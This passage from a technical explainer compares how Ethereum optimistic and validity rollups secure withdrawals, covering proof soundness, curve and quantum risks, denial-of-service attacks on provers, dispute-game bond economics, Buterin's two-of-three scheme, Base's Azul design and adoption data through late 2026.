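In 2025, researchers disproved the strongest forms of the conjecture. They did not show how to forge proofs in practice, but some systems turned out to be less secure than advertised. Kadianakis writes that a system advertised at 100 bits "might actually be 80", which would make forgery about a million times easier. Bitcoin's miners computed roughly 10²¹ hashes a second in 2025. At that rate, 2¹⁰⁰ attempts would take 40 years and 2⁸⁰ would take 20 minutes. A forger would need longer, because each attempt takes more work than computing a hash.

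In July, the Ethereum Foundation (2025) set its 100-bit and 128-bit security targets but allowed teams to rely on conjectures. In December, it began to ask for provable security. Until then, teams had quoted figures based on their own assumptions, as CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* reports, so the foundation built soundcalc, a tool that estimates every system's security in the same way.

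In *zkEVM Security Sprint*, Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026) later moved the 128-bit deadline from the end of 2026 to early December. They also asked each team for a written security argument for its whole zkVM by 1 December. They explain that analysing each part separately is not enough because security also depends on how the parts fit together.

It is unclear whether the teams met either deadline. Developers held a call ten days after the 100-bit deadline, and its summary, *L1-zkEVM breakout #05, June 10, 2026* (2026), gives no security levels. It mentions new bugs and unfinished work on the formal verification of SP1, Succinct's zkVM. Formal verification means using a computer to check a mathematical proof that software meets its specification.

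Formal verification has gone further on leanVM, a much smaller system: a minimal zkVM for combining signatures. Ethereum Foundation researcher Justin Drake announced in November 2026 that the verification was complete, according to the Taiwanese news report *以太坊leanVM完成形式化驗證 後量子轉型目標提前至2028年底* (蕃新聞, 2026).

### What depends on elliptic curves

If a contract checks only the wrapper around a hash-based proof, and the wrapper is the weaker of the two, strengthening the inner proof doesn't help. For example, if the inner proof has 128 bits of security and the wrapper has 100, a forger will attack the wrapper. In 2024, *Analyzing and Benchmarking ZK-Rollups* found that Polygon's rollup and ZKsync Era wrapped their hash-based proofs in pairing-based ones, while Scroll used a pairing-based system and Starknet a hash-based one. The Ethereum Foundation's 2025 requirements rule out wrappers with a trusted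 setup for proofs of Ethereum's own blocks.

Zellic's *BN254 security level* estimated that better attacks had reduced the security of BN254, the usual pairing curve for proofs on Ethereum, from 128 bits to about 102. The foundation gave a much stronger warning in December 2026, when it urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their funds, as Abrams reported. Its assurance about the Ethereum blockchain doesn't show that rollups are safe, because a rollup contract that checks proofs over a broken curve could accept a forged root even while Ethereum itself was working perfectly.

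A quantum computer would endanger these proofs even if ordinary computers could not. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large a quantum computer would need to be to break elliptic-curve cryptography. 蕃新聞 reports the figure as about 1,200 logical qubits, which are error-corrected units that each require many physical qubits. By September, researchers had halved the estimated resources for a key operation in the attack, according to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026).

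No quantum computer could do this as of mid-2026. But an attacker who recovered the secret s from a KZG setup just once could then forge proofs on an ordinary computer. Cryptonewz (2026) reports that Babbush and colleagues found major rollups and Ethereum's data-availability setup vulnerable, and that developers must upgrade each existing contract separately. Drake wants Ethereum to finish its own move to quantum-resistant cryptography by December 2028.

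Baird (2026) reported in *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* that US agencies called in early December for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, and that Drake urged the industry to prepare for all outcomes. Replacing validity proofs with challenges would remove only part of the danger from quantum computers. Disputes rely on hash functions, but most users' signatures rely on elliptic curves, as do the keys of people who can change a rollup's contract.

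### When a proof never arrives

A validity rollup also stops if a batch contains a transaction that its software can execute but its prover can't prove. Once that batch is on Ethereum, the operator can't simply drop the transaction, because later states depend on it.

Li and colleagues built a tool called fAmulet to look for bugs of this kind and others that stop transactions from becoming final. It sends a rollup many varied transactions, records which parts of the software each one runs, and alters later transactions to reach new parts. Polygon's rollup test-ran transactions and discarded those that caused errors, so fAmulet disguised the error-causing code until the test run was over.

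The tool found twelve previously unknown bugs in Polygon's rollup and one in Scroll, all of which the teams fixed. It also reproduced two known bugs in Optimism. The counts don't show which design is more reliable, since the researchers built the tool for Polygon's rollup. But validity rollups did have more new code that could contain bugs. Li and colleagues note that validity rollup developers typically wrote the execution software from scratch to make it easier to prove, while optimistic rollups commonly adapted Ethereum's existing software.

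An attacker can also slow a prover without finding a bug, by sending transactions that use little gas but take a long time to prove. Chaliasos and colleagues looked for the operations that needed the most proving work per unit of gas and built transactions from them. In their tests, these "prover killers" delayed finality by more than eight hours, about 94 times the normal delay of roughly five minutes, and cost the rollup $42.26 per block.

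Eight hours is still much less than a seven-day challenge window. But if the attacker keeps sending such transactions faster than the provers can handle them, the backlog grows. The rollup can add provers, raise its fees or limit these transactions.

A second attack in the same study works on both designs. The attacker sends transactions that do no computing but carry random data, which the rollup can't compress. These transactions fill the data space in each batch and crowd out other users. Filling three of Ethereum's blobs takes about 15.3 million gas on the rollup, too little to raise the rollup's gas price. On most of the rollups studied, the attacker could block other users for up to 30 minutes for less than 2 ether. On three of them, the attack could continue indefinitely for about 0.8 to 2.7 ether an hour.

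Arbitrum was harder to attack because it processes transactions roughly in order of arrival and raises its gas price sharply when use exceeds a target. Every rollup in the study was vulnerable to at least one of the two attacks, and every team has since adopted at least one of the suggested defences. As a long-term fix, the researchers recommend pricing computing, data and proving separately, so that attackers pay for whichever resource they use up.

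### Who else can produce the proof

If the usual prover fails, another can take over only if it has the data and suitable hardware and the contract accepts its proofs. In 2024, Polygon recommended a machine with more than 128 processor cores and over a terabyte of memory, according to *Analyzing and Benchmarking ZK-Rollups*. Scroll recommended four graphics cards and more than 192 gigabytes of memory. Since then, proving an Ethereum block has become feasible on a single workstation graphics card, so hardware is less of an obstacle.

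Permission can still be an obstacle. In the Polygon rollup that Li and colleagues studied, one approved organisation controlled all the parts that ran off Ethereum. If it ignored Dana, she could submit her withdrawal directly to Ethereum through a feature called forced batches. But the withdrawal also needed a proof, so she would still have to wait if the organisation had stopped proving.

A rollup's designers can reduce this risk by accepting valid proofs from anyone, though anyone could then exploit a flaw in the verifier. They can also add an escape hatch, which lets users withdraw directly against the last final root after a long outage. The escape hatch is less useful if Dana's money is in a shared lending pool or an exchange on the rollup, because the contract then needs rules for dividing the pooled funds.

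Public records of delays don't always show whether a prover failed, because an operator's decision can also cause a missed update. Such a decision probably caused ZKsync Era's long gap in October.

### Emergency councils and upgrade keys

Someone has to be able to repair a rollup when its proof system has a flaw. Many rollups give this power to an emergency council, whose members each hold a key. If enough members sign, they can immediately replace the rollup's contract, even with one that sends them all the money. Fraud proofs and validity proofs can't prevent this, because the new contract can ignore them.

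Suppose a council has twelve members and nine must sign. Nine dishonest members, or a thief with nine keys, can take everything. If four members are unreachable, the other eight can't make an urgent repair. Lowering the requirement to six signatures would let the council act with six members missing, but a thief would then need only six keys.

The council also needs time to notice a problem. In an optimistic rollup, its members can use the challenge window to stop a false root that a faulty dispute system would let through. If a validity rollup pays out immediately, the money may be gone before they meet. ZKsync Era's one-day wait gives its council some of that time but slows withdrawals.

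A rollup can announce planned changes in advance so that users can leave before they take effect. If it gives ten days' notice, a user has three days to decide when withdrawals take seven days, and nine when they take one. This protects users only if nobody can skip the notice period, and an emergency council usually can.

Ye and colleagues report that the developers of optimistic rollups eventually want to give up their upgrade powers. The researchers consider this "ill-advised and unrealistic" for Arbitrum's and Optimism's designs. In both, the contract stores a commitment to the exact program it enforces, so even a small software fix requires changing the contract. If the contract instead checked execution against Ethereum's own instructions, most software updates would not require changing it. Validity rollups have a similar problem when a new version of the prover needs a new verifier,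 as Scroll's fix did.

A rollup can allow its council to make immediate repairs only for bugs that someone has demonstrated on the base chain, as L2BEAT requires for Stage 2. For example, someone could show that the chain accepts two proofs that lead from the same starting state and transactions to different roots. This limit makes it harder for the council to steal, but it also prevents members from immediately repairing a flaw they find by reading the code unless someone first demonstrates it on the base chain.

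## Designs that combine challenges with validity proofs

An optimistic rollup can keep its challenge window and use validity proofs only to settle disputes. Alice posts a state root without a proof, and if someone objects, a single proof replaces the roughly 70 moves of bisection. L2BEAT still classifies a rollup with these one-shot ZK fraud proofs as optimistic, because the rollup can accept a root that nobody has proved.

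A rollup can also have several independent systems check the same root and pay out quickly only if they agree. Base has used a version of this since May 2026.

### Proving a false claim wrong

In Kailua, a dispute system from the zkVM developer RISC Zero, the objector produces the proof. *Best of Both Worlds?* (Coutinho and Teixeira, 2025) describes the procedure. Alice divides the computation into slices and posts the state hash at the end of each one. Carol runs the computation herself and compares the hashes. The first mismatch identifies a slice that starts from a correct state and ends in a false one. Carol proves the correct result of that slice, and the contract rejects Alice's whole claim and gives Alice's bond to Carol.

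The list of hashes makes bisection unnecessary, but Alice has to post it with every claim, even if no one objects. With shorter slices, each proof takes less computation, but the list is longer.

According to a copy of Kailua's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the worst-case proof covers an estimated 100 billion processor cycles and would cost about $100 and take about an hour on Bonsai, a commercial proving service. Each participant needs only a fixed deposit, whereas deposits in Optimism's bisection game grow with the number of claims and challenges.

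### Proving a true claim right

Optimism's newer design puts the burden of proof on the claim's defenders. Under the *ZK Dispute Game* specification, Carol can challenge Alice's root by posting a bond, without proving anything. Her challenge sets a new deadline. If anyone submits a valid proof of the root by then, the root stands. Otherwise, the contract rejects it and every later root that builds on it. The contract allows only one challenge per root, because a second could reset the deadline.

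Optimism's *ZK Dispute Game Mechanics* sets out who gets the money. Suppose Alice and Carol each post 1 ether:

| What happens after Carol's challenge | Alice gets | Carol gets | An outside prover gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody proves the root | nothing | 2 ether | – |
| Alice proves it | 2 ether | nothing | – |
| Someone else proves it | 1 ether | nothing | 1 ether |

Succinct's OP Succinct Lite also settles a challenge in one step. X Layer, a rollup owned by the crypto exchange OKX, uses Succinct's software and began trying this kind of dispute on a test network in spring 2026. OKX's *X Layer Hybrid Proof* (2026) explains that a challenged proposer who doesn't produce a proof in time loses.

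On 3 December 2026, Optimism released op-zk-proposer, a program that posts roots and, if someone challenges one, requests a proof from Succinct's network of provers. According to Cryptured's *Optimism releases tools for zero-knowledge dispute proofs* (2026), the program defends only its own operator's roots, and a separate tool challenges other people's. The release doesn't show that withdrawals from Optimism's main chain have changed.

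An operator can also have the program request a proof for every root, and a proved root doesn't have to wait for the challenge window to close. A rollup can start with proofs only for disputes and later prove every root without replacing its contract.

These designs avoid proving undisputed roots, but they take on some of the risks of validity proofs. If the proof system has a flaw, a cheat can defend a false root with a forged proof. A true root can also lose a dispute if the provers run out of memory or time. Optimism warns that an attacker could cause this by filling blocks with messages that take a lot of computation to prove, then challenging a true root that covers them. As a safeguard, a guardian can pause the system or cancel individual disputes before they take effect.

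### Does one proof shorten the wait?

X Layer's test network cut the challenge window from seven days to one. The main purpose of the seven days is to protect against censorship, although OKX says they were there to accommodate many rounds of bisection. Coutinho and Teixeira conclude that a one-shot system also needs a week-long window, because colluding validators can block a challenger's only transaction as easily as the first of 35 in a bisection dispute.

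Succinct gives example settings for OP Succinct Lite that allow seven days for a challenge and one more for the proof.

One-shot proofs help if the rollup's designers plan only for weaker censorship, which delays each move by a few hours but can't block it. Coutinho and Teixeira say that both kinds of system could shorten their windows equally if people accepted a one-day limit on censorship. That is true if attackers can block moves for one day in total, but not if they can delay every move.

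### What a lone defender would need

In their review of Kailua, Coutinho and Teixeira mainly object that one honest person can keep the money safe but may not be able to prevent withdrawals from stalling. Coutinho works at Cartesi, the company behind Dave, a competing system.

One example is BOB, a rollup that uses Kailua. It produces a block every two seconds, with a target of 5 million gas per block. Each claim covers 12 hours, or 21,600 blocks, divided into 3,600 slices of six blocks. With a seven-day challenge window, 14 claims are open at any time.

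Suppose an attacker posts 3,600 false versions of each claim, each with an error in a different slice. The lone defender then has to prove every slice of every claim. At $0.33 per block, this costs

3,600 × 6 × 14 × $0.33 ≈ $100,000 a week

The defender also has to pay for the proofs before collecting any of the attacker's bonds. If she has only a hundredth of the computing power needed, the rollup will finalise claims at a hundredth of its normal speed for as long as the attack lasts. Proving one block after another, at 3.5 minutes each, would take about two years for one week's blocks. (Coutinho and Teixeira say one year, but their own figures give two.)

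In Dave, the defender proves only one block per match. Against a million false claims, the defender would prove at most about 140 blocks (47 rounds of three matches), though withdrawals could take several weeks. On BOB, the defender might have to prove 302,400 blocks.

Coutinho and Teixeira consider several replies. The defender could buy proofs from a commercial service, but she would still need the money in advance and would depend on the service. Several defenders could share the work, but the rollup would then depend on more than one honest person. A third reply is that the attacker's bonds will pay for everything. According to the copy of Kailua's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, for example, the dishonest party bears all proving costs.

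### How an attacker can recover the bond

The dishonest party avoids the costs if he can collect his own bond. The simplest way to do this is to copy Carol's proof when she broadcasts it and get the copy onto Ethereum first. A designer can prevent this by including the reward address in the proof, so that Carol still receives the reward if someone copies it.

But the attacker knows where his error is, so he can prepare his own refutation before he posts the false claim and submit it just before Carol submits hers. He gets his bond back, and Carol has paid for a proof that earns nothing. He can also put one error in a slice that is expensive to prove and another in a slice that is cheap to prove. If Carol has to refute the expensive one and he can refute the cheap one, he spends less than she does. Paying only for a proof of the earliest error removes this advantage, but he can still make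 her spend as much as he does.

The best remedy that Coutinho and Teixeira found is to destroy half of each lost bond. An attacker who refutes himself then loses the other half, so the defender's advantage is

bond / (2 × cost of one proof)

They consider an advantage of 100 the minimum. On BOB, proving a slice costs about $2 at their prices, and the bond is 0.5 ether, or $664 with ether at $1,328. This gives an advantage of more than 160. To make the defender spend $100,000, the attacker would have to post 50,400 bonds and lose 12,600 ether, almost $17 million.

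The remedy works less well on a faster rollup. With 400 times as much gas, a slice would cost about $790, and the bond would have to be about $158,000. Coutinho and Teixeira put the bond at $26,000, which is enough for one block but not for a six-block slice. Honest proposers have to post the same bond, so a large one keeps many people from becoming proposers.

A similar trick seems possible in Optimism's design, judging by its bond rules. The attacker challenges Alice's true root, waits while she makes her proof, and submits his own first. As the outside prover, he gets his challenge bond back. Alice keeps her bond, but nobody reimburses her for her proof. He gains much less by challenging his own false root. He recovers both bonds, but Carol loses at most a transaction fee, because a challenger doesn't need a proof.

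Honest defenders can also waste money by competing with one another. If ten of them each spend $2 to refute the same claim, only one gets paid and the other nine waste $18 in total. Coutinho and Teixeira considered letting each defender join at random. They calculated that with H defenders, a reward r and a proof cost c, about √(Hr/c) of them would make a proof, so the waste would grow with H.

This result looks wrong. With 100 defenders and a reward of four times the cost c of a proof, the formula predicts 20 proofs. Each of those 20 defenders would spend c for a one-in-20 chance of winning 4c, an expected 0.2c, so most would do better to stay out. The equation seems to multiply the cost, but not the reward, by the chance of joining. If both are multiplied by that chance, about four defenders make a proof, whether there are 100 or 1,000. Defenders still only break even on average, so they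 have little reason to keep provers ready.

### What cheaper proofs change

Unlike the objection about censorship, the $100,000 weekly cost depends on the price of a proof. When Coutinho and Teixeira wrote in September 2025, proving an Ethereum block cost about 6 cents on average. It now costs about 0.56 cents with OpenVM 2.1 Preview. If the price of proving BOB's blocks has fallen by the same proportion, the weekly cost is now about $9,400.

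The cost may be even lower. A week of BOB at its target contains as much gas as 50,400 Ethereum blocks of 30 million gas each, which would cost $280 to prove. Kailua's team reports that rollup blocks take about four times as much proving, which raises the total to about $1,100.

| | BOB's target in the example | 400 times as much gas |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly cost, 2025 estimate | $100,000 | $40 million |
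| Weekly cost at late-2026 prices | $1,100 to $9,400 | $450,000 to $3.8 million |
| RTX 5090 cards running all week | 7 to 56 | 2,700 to 22,000 |

OpenVM's production version could roughly triple the new figures. Even so, a dedicated individual could now defend BOB alone at the low end, because seven cards draw about 4 kilowatts, well within the 10 kilowatts that the Ethereum Foundation allows for proving at home. The high end would require a small data centre.

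Cheaper proofs also make self-refutation less attractive if the contract destroys half the bond. On BOB, the attacker would now lose more than $1,000 for each dollar he costs the defender.

The objection about faster rollups still holds. Coutinho and Teixeira note that if traffic grows 400-fold, proving costs must fall by 99.75% to keep the defender's bill the same. Those costs have fallen by about 90% in a little over a year, which is fast but not enough. Dave is less affected because its defender proves only a few blocks. But she would probably need more than the laptop that Coutinho and Teixeira mention, because she still has to re-run all of the rollup's transactions.

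Shoup's hybrid limits costs differently, by letting the defender prove the whole period once after about ten disputes. But the defender still needs enough computing power to prove everything while an attack lasts.

### Two votes out of three

With one-shot proofs, a rollup still depends on one proof system whenever there is a dispute. Buterin (2025), in *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap*, proposed dividing the decision among three systems: a validity proof, an optimistic dispute, and a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a protected area of a processor that runs a program and signs the result with a key that the machine's operator can't read. It costs far less than a validity proof, but users have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer.

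Buterin's rules are:

- If a validity proof and a TEE both support a root, it becomes final immediately.
- If only one of them supports it, it becomes final after seven days, provided that the optimistic dispute also comes out in its favour.
- A security council, if there is one, can change the TEE's program immediately but has to give 30 days' notice before changing the other two systems.

He argues that this is the only arrangement that meets three goals. Suppose there are three votes and two of them decide. Let zk, tee, op and sc be the numbers of votes that go to validity proofs, TEEs, optimistic disputes and the security council:

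zk + tee + op + sc = 3

Results should normally be final at once. Disputes and councils are too slow for that, so the fast systems need two votes between them:

zk + tee ≥ 2

Systems that require trust should never be able to approve a root by themselves:

tee + sc < 2

Finally, a bug in validity proofs shouldn't be enough to approve a false root:

zk < 2

The last condition allows validity proofs at most one vote, so the first requires at least one TEE. The middle condition rules out a second TEE and gives the council no vote. With one vote for validity proofs and one for the TEE, the third has to go to the optimistic dispute.

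A thief who can forge validity proofs still has to wait seven days without the TEE's signature on his false root, and anyone can defeat him in a dispute. He faces the same wait and the same risk of dispute if he steals a TEE key but can't forge a proof. He can take the money at once only if he breaks both. If one of the two merely stops working, users can still withdraw after seven days.

Buterin didn't want to give two of the votes to different validity-proof systems, because they often share code. An attacker could also find a bug in one system and keep it secret until he found one in the other. The OpenVM pairing bug shows that such a search is realistic. Chaliasos and Pham scanned the code with general-purpose AI models and repeated the scan as new models came out, and attackers can do the same.

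Buterin allows the optimistic vote to use a one-shot proof from a second zkVM. A thief would then need both a forged proof in the first zkVM and a failure that stopped honest people from making a valid proof in the second to get a false root accepted. He considers this combination much less likely than forged proofs in both zkVMs.

### How Base checks its withdrawals

Base's Azul upgrade is the largest test of this idea. Base (2026) says that Buterin's roadmap inspired the design and that the upgrade went live on 28 May 2026, about two weeks later than planned.

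Until then, Base had settled disputes by bisection. Base gives two reasons for the change. Withdrawals took at least seven days, and a false root could have become final if challengers had run out of money for disputes. Now nobody can post a root without some kind of proof:

1. An approved proposer asks a TEE in Amazon's cloud to re-run a range of blocks. The TEE signs the resulting root.
2. The proposer compares it with Base's own records and posts it on Ethereum with the signature and a bond.
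3. Anyone can add a validity proof of the same root. With both proofs, it becomes final after one day.
4. Anyone who finds an error can instead prove a different result for part of the range. This defeats the root and wins the proposer's bond.
5. If nobody adds or disproves anything, the root becomes final on the TEE's signature alone. This took seven days at first and has taken five since the Beryl upgrade in late June.

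Anyone can also post a root with a validity proof and no TEE signature. That root has to wait five days too, unless a TEE later confirms it.

The entry requirement solves much of the problem that Coutinho and Teixeira found in Kailua. An attacker can't post thousands of false roots, because each needs a TEE signature or a validity proof, and can't challenge a true root without a proof either. A lone defender therefore has little to do unless one of the systems has already failed. But if Base's approved proposers stop, outsiders have to prove every new root, which takes the proving capacity of a validity rollup.

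The contract can also detect some failures automatically. If a thief exploits a flaw in the validity-proof system to support a false root, an honest prover can submit a proof of the true result. The same verifier has then accepted two contradictory answers. According to Base's *Proof Contracts*, the contract responds by removing the thief's proof and accepting nothing more from that verifier until someone upgrades or reconfigures the system. Two contradictory TEE signatures have the same effect on the TEE verifier.

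### Where Base departs from Buterin's scheme

Base has two proof systems, where Buterin wanted three independent votes:

| Situation | Buterin's scheme | Base since late June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Validity proof and TEE agree | Final immediately | Final after one day |
| Only one supports the root | Seven days, and the optimistic dispute must favour the root | Five days, if nobody disproves it |
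| They contradict each other | The optimistic dispute decides | The validity proof wins unless another one contradicts it |
| Neither supports the root | Never final | Never final |

Base's one-day wait protects users if the TEE and validity proof systems fail together. Under Buterin's rules, a thief with a stolen TEE key and a forged validity proof could take the money immediately. On Base, an honest prover has a day to expose the contradiction, and a guardian can cancel the root during that time.

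The missing third system matters more when a root has only a TEE signature. Base uses SP1, Succinct's zkVM, both to confirm roots and to disprove them. If SP1 couldn't prove a block, outsiders couldn't overturn a false TEE-signed root that covered it. Nor could they do so after a contradiction had shut down the validity-proof verifier. Unless Base also suspended withdrawals, roots with only a TEE signature could still become final, and users would depend on Base's own challenger and the guardian to stop a false one. In Buterin's scheme, a separate dispute system would still be available.

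Base's two systems are also not fully independent. Before the contract trusts a new TEE key, it checks a validity proof that the key belongs to a genuine TEE. The proof also identifies the program the TEE is running. A flaw in that proof system could therefore weaken the TEE side too, although only Base's administrators can register a key.

Base (2026) explains the reduction from seven days to five by arguing that the window no longer has to leave time for a long dispute and now serves mainly to let people detect and disable a faulty prover. ZKsync Era's precautionary wait has a similar purpose. But if the TEE signs a false root, someone still has to get a validity proof or the guardian's cancellation onto Ethereum within five days, so censorship remains a danger.

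Base also reported in June that few withdrawals used the one-day route, because the validity proof cost too much. Most relied on a TEE signature and a five-day wait.

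## How rollups have moved towards validity proofs

People have predicted a shift to validity proofs since before the first general-purpose rollups opened. So far, most of the large optimistic rollups have either announced plans to adopt validity proofs or, like Base, added them while keeping a challenge window. Mantle is the only large one confirmed to have started requiring a validity proof for every state root.

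### The early arguments

StarkWare argued for validity proofs in a post from around the end of 2019. The company said that the cost of attacking an optimistic rollup doesn't rise with the amount of money inside, so a large enough sum will eventually attract a thief. It also compared the one-week wait to withdraw from an optimistic rollup with the ten minutes or so needed to make a validity proof. At that ratio, a liquidity provider like Carol needs about 1,000 times as much money to advance withdrawals from an optimistic rollup as from one that uses validity proofs.

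Neither argument has held up as well as StarkWare expected. It called optimistic rollups "likely to break" under large sums, but Arbitrum One held about $10 billion in October 2026. That isn't a clean test, since for years only approved parties could take part in Arbitrum's disputes. The withdrawal wait on optimistic rollups is also only about seven times as long as ZKsync Era's precautionary wait of a day.

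StarkWare also pointed out that an optimistic rollup has to publish its users' signatures so that challengers can check them. A validity proof can show that the prover checked the signatures, so they don't need to take up space on the base chain. For simple payments, StarkWare estimated that signatures and similar data took up three to five times as much space as the payments themselves.

StarkWare estimated that fraud proofs and validity proofs take roughly the same amount of computation. If 100 watchers re-run every batch, they do about as much work as one prover that needs 100 times as much computation as running the batch. But StarkWare reached that overhead with operations chosen to be easy to prove. For ordinary programs, the overhead could still be a factor of a million or more in 2022.

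The best argument for optimistic rollups was that they could run existing Ethereum programs without anyone having to pay for proofs. StarkWare acknowledged the compatibility advantage and replied only that it was optimistic about proving general programs.

In *An Incomplete Guide to Rollups* (2021), Vitalik Buterin expected optimistic rollups to lead at first for general-purpose programs and validity rollups to win in the longer run. At the ETHSeoul conference in 2022, he said he expected all rollups to rely mainly on cryptographic proofs in about ten years, according to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin says ZK-Rollups will be Ethereum’s main Layer-2 solution*.

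### Why optimistic rollups led

The optimistic rollups Arbitrum and Optimism opened in August and December 2021, according to Blockworks. Validity proofs then took hours or days to generate and didn't work with Ethereum's virtual machine, according to Bankless (2025). Even Succinct, which sells validity proofs, says optimistic rollups were "the most viable option" at the time.

An optimistic rollup could also open before its dispute system was ready. OP Mainnet, Optimism's main chain, had no working fault proofs until June 2024, according to The Block's *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization* (2024). Base followed that October. Before these dates, users of each chain had to trust particular people to keep false roots out. The early lead of optimistic rollups is therefore better evidence of how quickly developers could launch them than of how well fraud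 proofs protect money.

### Announcements and live rules

Mantle announced its move to validity proofs in December 2024 and promised withdrawals in an hour. The new rules took effect on 16 September 2025, according to L2BEAT's *Mantle*. Edward Li's post on Succinct's blog, *Mantle Upgrades to OP Succinct on Mainnet*, gives one hour for finality but six for withdrawals.

An engineering group can still switch Mantle back to accepting roots without proofs, using three of its seven keys. Only approved proposers can post roots on Mantle, so withdrawals freeze if they stop. OP Mainnet, which still uses bisection, lets anyone post a root. L2BEAT places Mantle at Stage 0 and OP Mainnet at the higher Stage 1, even though Mantle has the stronger proof requirement.

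Bankless named World Chain as the next rollup to move after Mantle, but this move is unconfirmed because L2BEAT's autumn 2026 list of chains using Succinct's verifier contains only Base, Mantle, Celo, X Layer and Morph. Bankless published its article three weeks before Mantle's own rules changed, so being named in it doesn't show that a rollup had already switched.

Base left Optimism's shared governance system in March 2026 and introduced its combination of TEE signatures and validity proofs in late May. L2BEAT's *Base Chain* still classifies Base as an optimistic rollup. Base doesn't normally request a validity proof when it posts a root, though it may attach one to every root in the future.

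Base has since stopped using validity proofs for one task, checking that a new TEE key is genuine. The Cobalt upgrade, which L2BEAT recorded on 2 October, replaced that proof with a direct check of the TEE's certificates, so a flaw in the proof system can no longer let in a false key.

Optimism (2026) announced on 12 February that Succinct would be its first preferred supplier of validity proofs, starting with OP Mainnet, with the eventual aim of instant withdrawals. But OP Mainnet kept bisection in a major upgrade on 24 September, according to L2BEAT's *OP Mainnet*. Each side still starts with a clock of three and a half days. The bonds in a full-length dispute total 691 ether, or about $918,000 at $1,328 per ether.

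op-zk-proposer was released in December, but on 8 December Cryptured was still waiting for a dated notice naming a chain and a withdrawal route. Dana would therefore still have to wait a week to withdraw from OP Mainnet.

Through its venture arm, Tandem, Arbitrum's developer Offchain Labs began a one-year exclusive collaboration with Succinct in August 2025. The agreement did not convert Arbitrum One to validity proofs. "It's up to deployers or the DAO to adopt it", co-founder Steven Goldfeder said in Blockworks' *Succinct ties up with Tandem*. The DAO is the organisation of token holders that governs Arbitrum One.

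A year later, Arbitrum had extended BoLD to accept validity proofs. Under the plan, a root becomes final as soon as a validity proof and a new committee both support it. If no proof arrives, the root goes through the usual challenge window. The developers still had to cut costs and prove Arbitrum's inbox, the record on Ethereum of messages sent to the rollup. Without the inbox step, a validity proof could presumably show that some messages produced the new root, but not that they were the messages recorded on Ethereum. As of August 2026, Offchain Labs had not yet put the upgrade to the DAO.

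### Where the money is

According to L2BEAT, Ethereum's rollups secured $30.98 billion on 25 October 2026, a third less than a year earlier. The table groups that value by how each rollup checks roots, using L2BEAT's labels. The last column counts only assets locked in a rollup's own contracts on Ethereum, which a thief could withdraw directly with a false root. The rest of the value is in tokens issued on the rollup itself or brought over by outside bridges.

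| How the rollup checks roots | All value | Locked in its own contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection after a challenge (mainly Arbitrum One and OP Mainnet) | $12.3 billion (40%) | $4.5 billion (47%) |
| A single validity proof after a challenge (mainly Base) | $15.2 billion (49%) | $2.8 billion (29%) |
| A validity proof for every root (mainly Mantle and Lighter) | $3.5 billion (11%) | $2.3 billion (24%) |

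Optimistic rollups still hold 89% of the value in rollups by the usual measure. But Base accounts for more than half of that, and most of its assets don't depend directly on its proof system. Validity rollups hold almost a quarter of the assets that proofs protect directly.

Validity rollups are further ahead in activity because of one application. In early May 2026, Lighter, a trading exchange with its own validity rollup, handled about 983 user operations a second, compared with 120 on Base and 15 on Arbitrum One, according to L2BEAT. Validity proofs suit Lighter because it runs one fixed program, so its developers can design a prover for that program.

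Most other validity rollups lost value between early May and late October. Katana lost 78%, Starknet 38%, Linea 30% and ZKsync Era 25%. Excluding Lighter, which grew by more than half, validity rollups lost a combined 28%. The type of proof probably isn't the main reason, because Arbitrum One lost 36% over the same period while Base gained 20%.

Some rollups have closed or are no longer on L2BEAT's lists. Polygon announced in 2025 that it would retire its validity rollup, which is on neither of L2BEAT's 2026 lists. Three small validity rollups (Loopring, Zk.Money and ZERO Network) and one optimistic rollup (BOB) dropped off between May and October. A rollup can also leave the list because L2BEAT has reclassified it, so these four may not all have closed.

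### Why operators are adding proofs

Cheaper proving made the switch to validity proofs affordable, but it doesn't explain why Mantle committed around the end of 2024, when proving an Ethereum block still cost more than a dollar. Mantle could afford to move early because it had a lot of money and little traffic. Succinct's Li wrote that proving cost as little as $0.002 per transaction. At May 2026 activity levels, that comes to about $41,000 a year for Mantle and $7.6 million for Base. Prices have fallen since Li wrote, but Base would still have to prove about 185 times as many operations as Mantle.

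The arrival of zkVMs probably mattered as much as the price. Mantle had modified Optimism's software, and the specialised provers it first considered would have needed new hand-written circuits for those changes. With SP1, Mantle's developers could write the rollup's rules as an ordinary program. Arbitrum likewise runs the same code in SP1 as in its optimistic prover. This removes much of the compatibility advantage that optimistic rollups had in 2021.

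Every operator also mentions faster withdrawals. Optimism expects them to help custody providers, which hold assets for clients, and market makers, which need money on several chains. Few withdrawals had used Base's costly one-day route by June, so it is less clear how much users will pay for speed. Mantle's value was more than $2 billion when it switched and has since fallen to $1.3 billion, about the same proportional drop as for rollups as a whole. Faster withdrawals may have kept it from losing more, but they didn't bring an obvious inflow.

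Base also changed its design because it wants to reach Stage 2, which requires a way to detect proof-system bugs on the base chain. The new design provides one, according to The Defiant's *Base Launches Azul Upgrade, Takes Step Toward Stage 2 Decentralization*.

Proving companies have encouraged the move towards validity proofs and sometimes made it look further along than it is. Succinct's chief executive, Uma Roy, predicts that every rollup will become a ZK rollup. When Optimism chose Succinct in February, the company added OP Mainnet's $2 billion to the value it said it secured, bringing the total to $5.5 billion. But nine months later, OP Mainnet was still settling disputes by bisection.

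Goldfeder disagreed with Roy about where the move towards validity proofs would end, even as his company began working with hers. He thought validity rollups were slower, more expensive and less mature than optimistic ones, and he told Blockworks in August 2025 that he expected Arbitrum to become an optimistic rollup "that can be closed out more quickly by ZK proof". He had a commercial interest in this view, since his company built the largest rollup that relied on bisection, but Roy had an equally strong interest in the opposite view.

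His objection about cost is much weaker now that proving prices have fallen by about 90%. His objection about maturity is still reasonable, given Scroll's flawed verifier and ZKsync Era's precautionary wait. So far, Goldfeder's forecast fits the largest rollups better than Roy's. Base has built a version of the hybrid Goldfeder described, and Arbitrum plans another.

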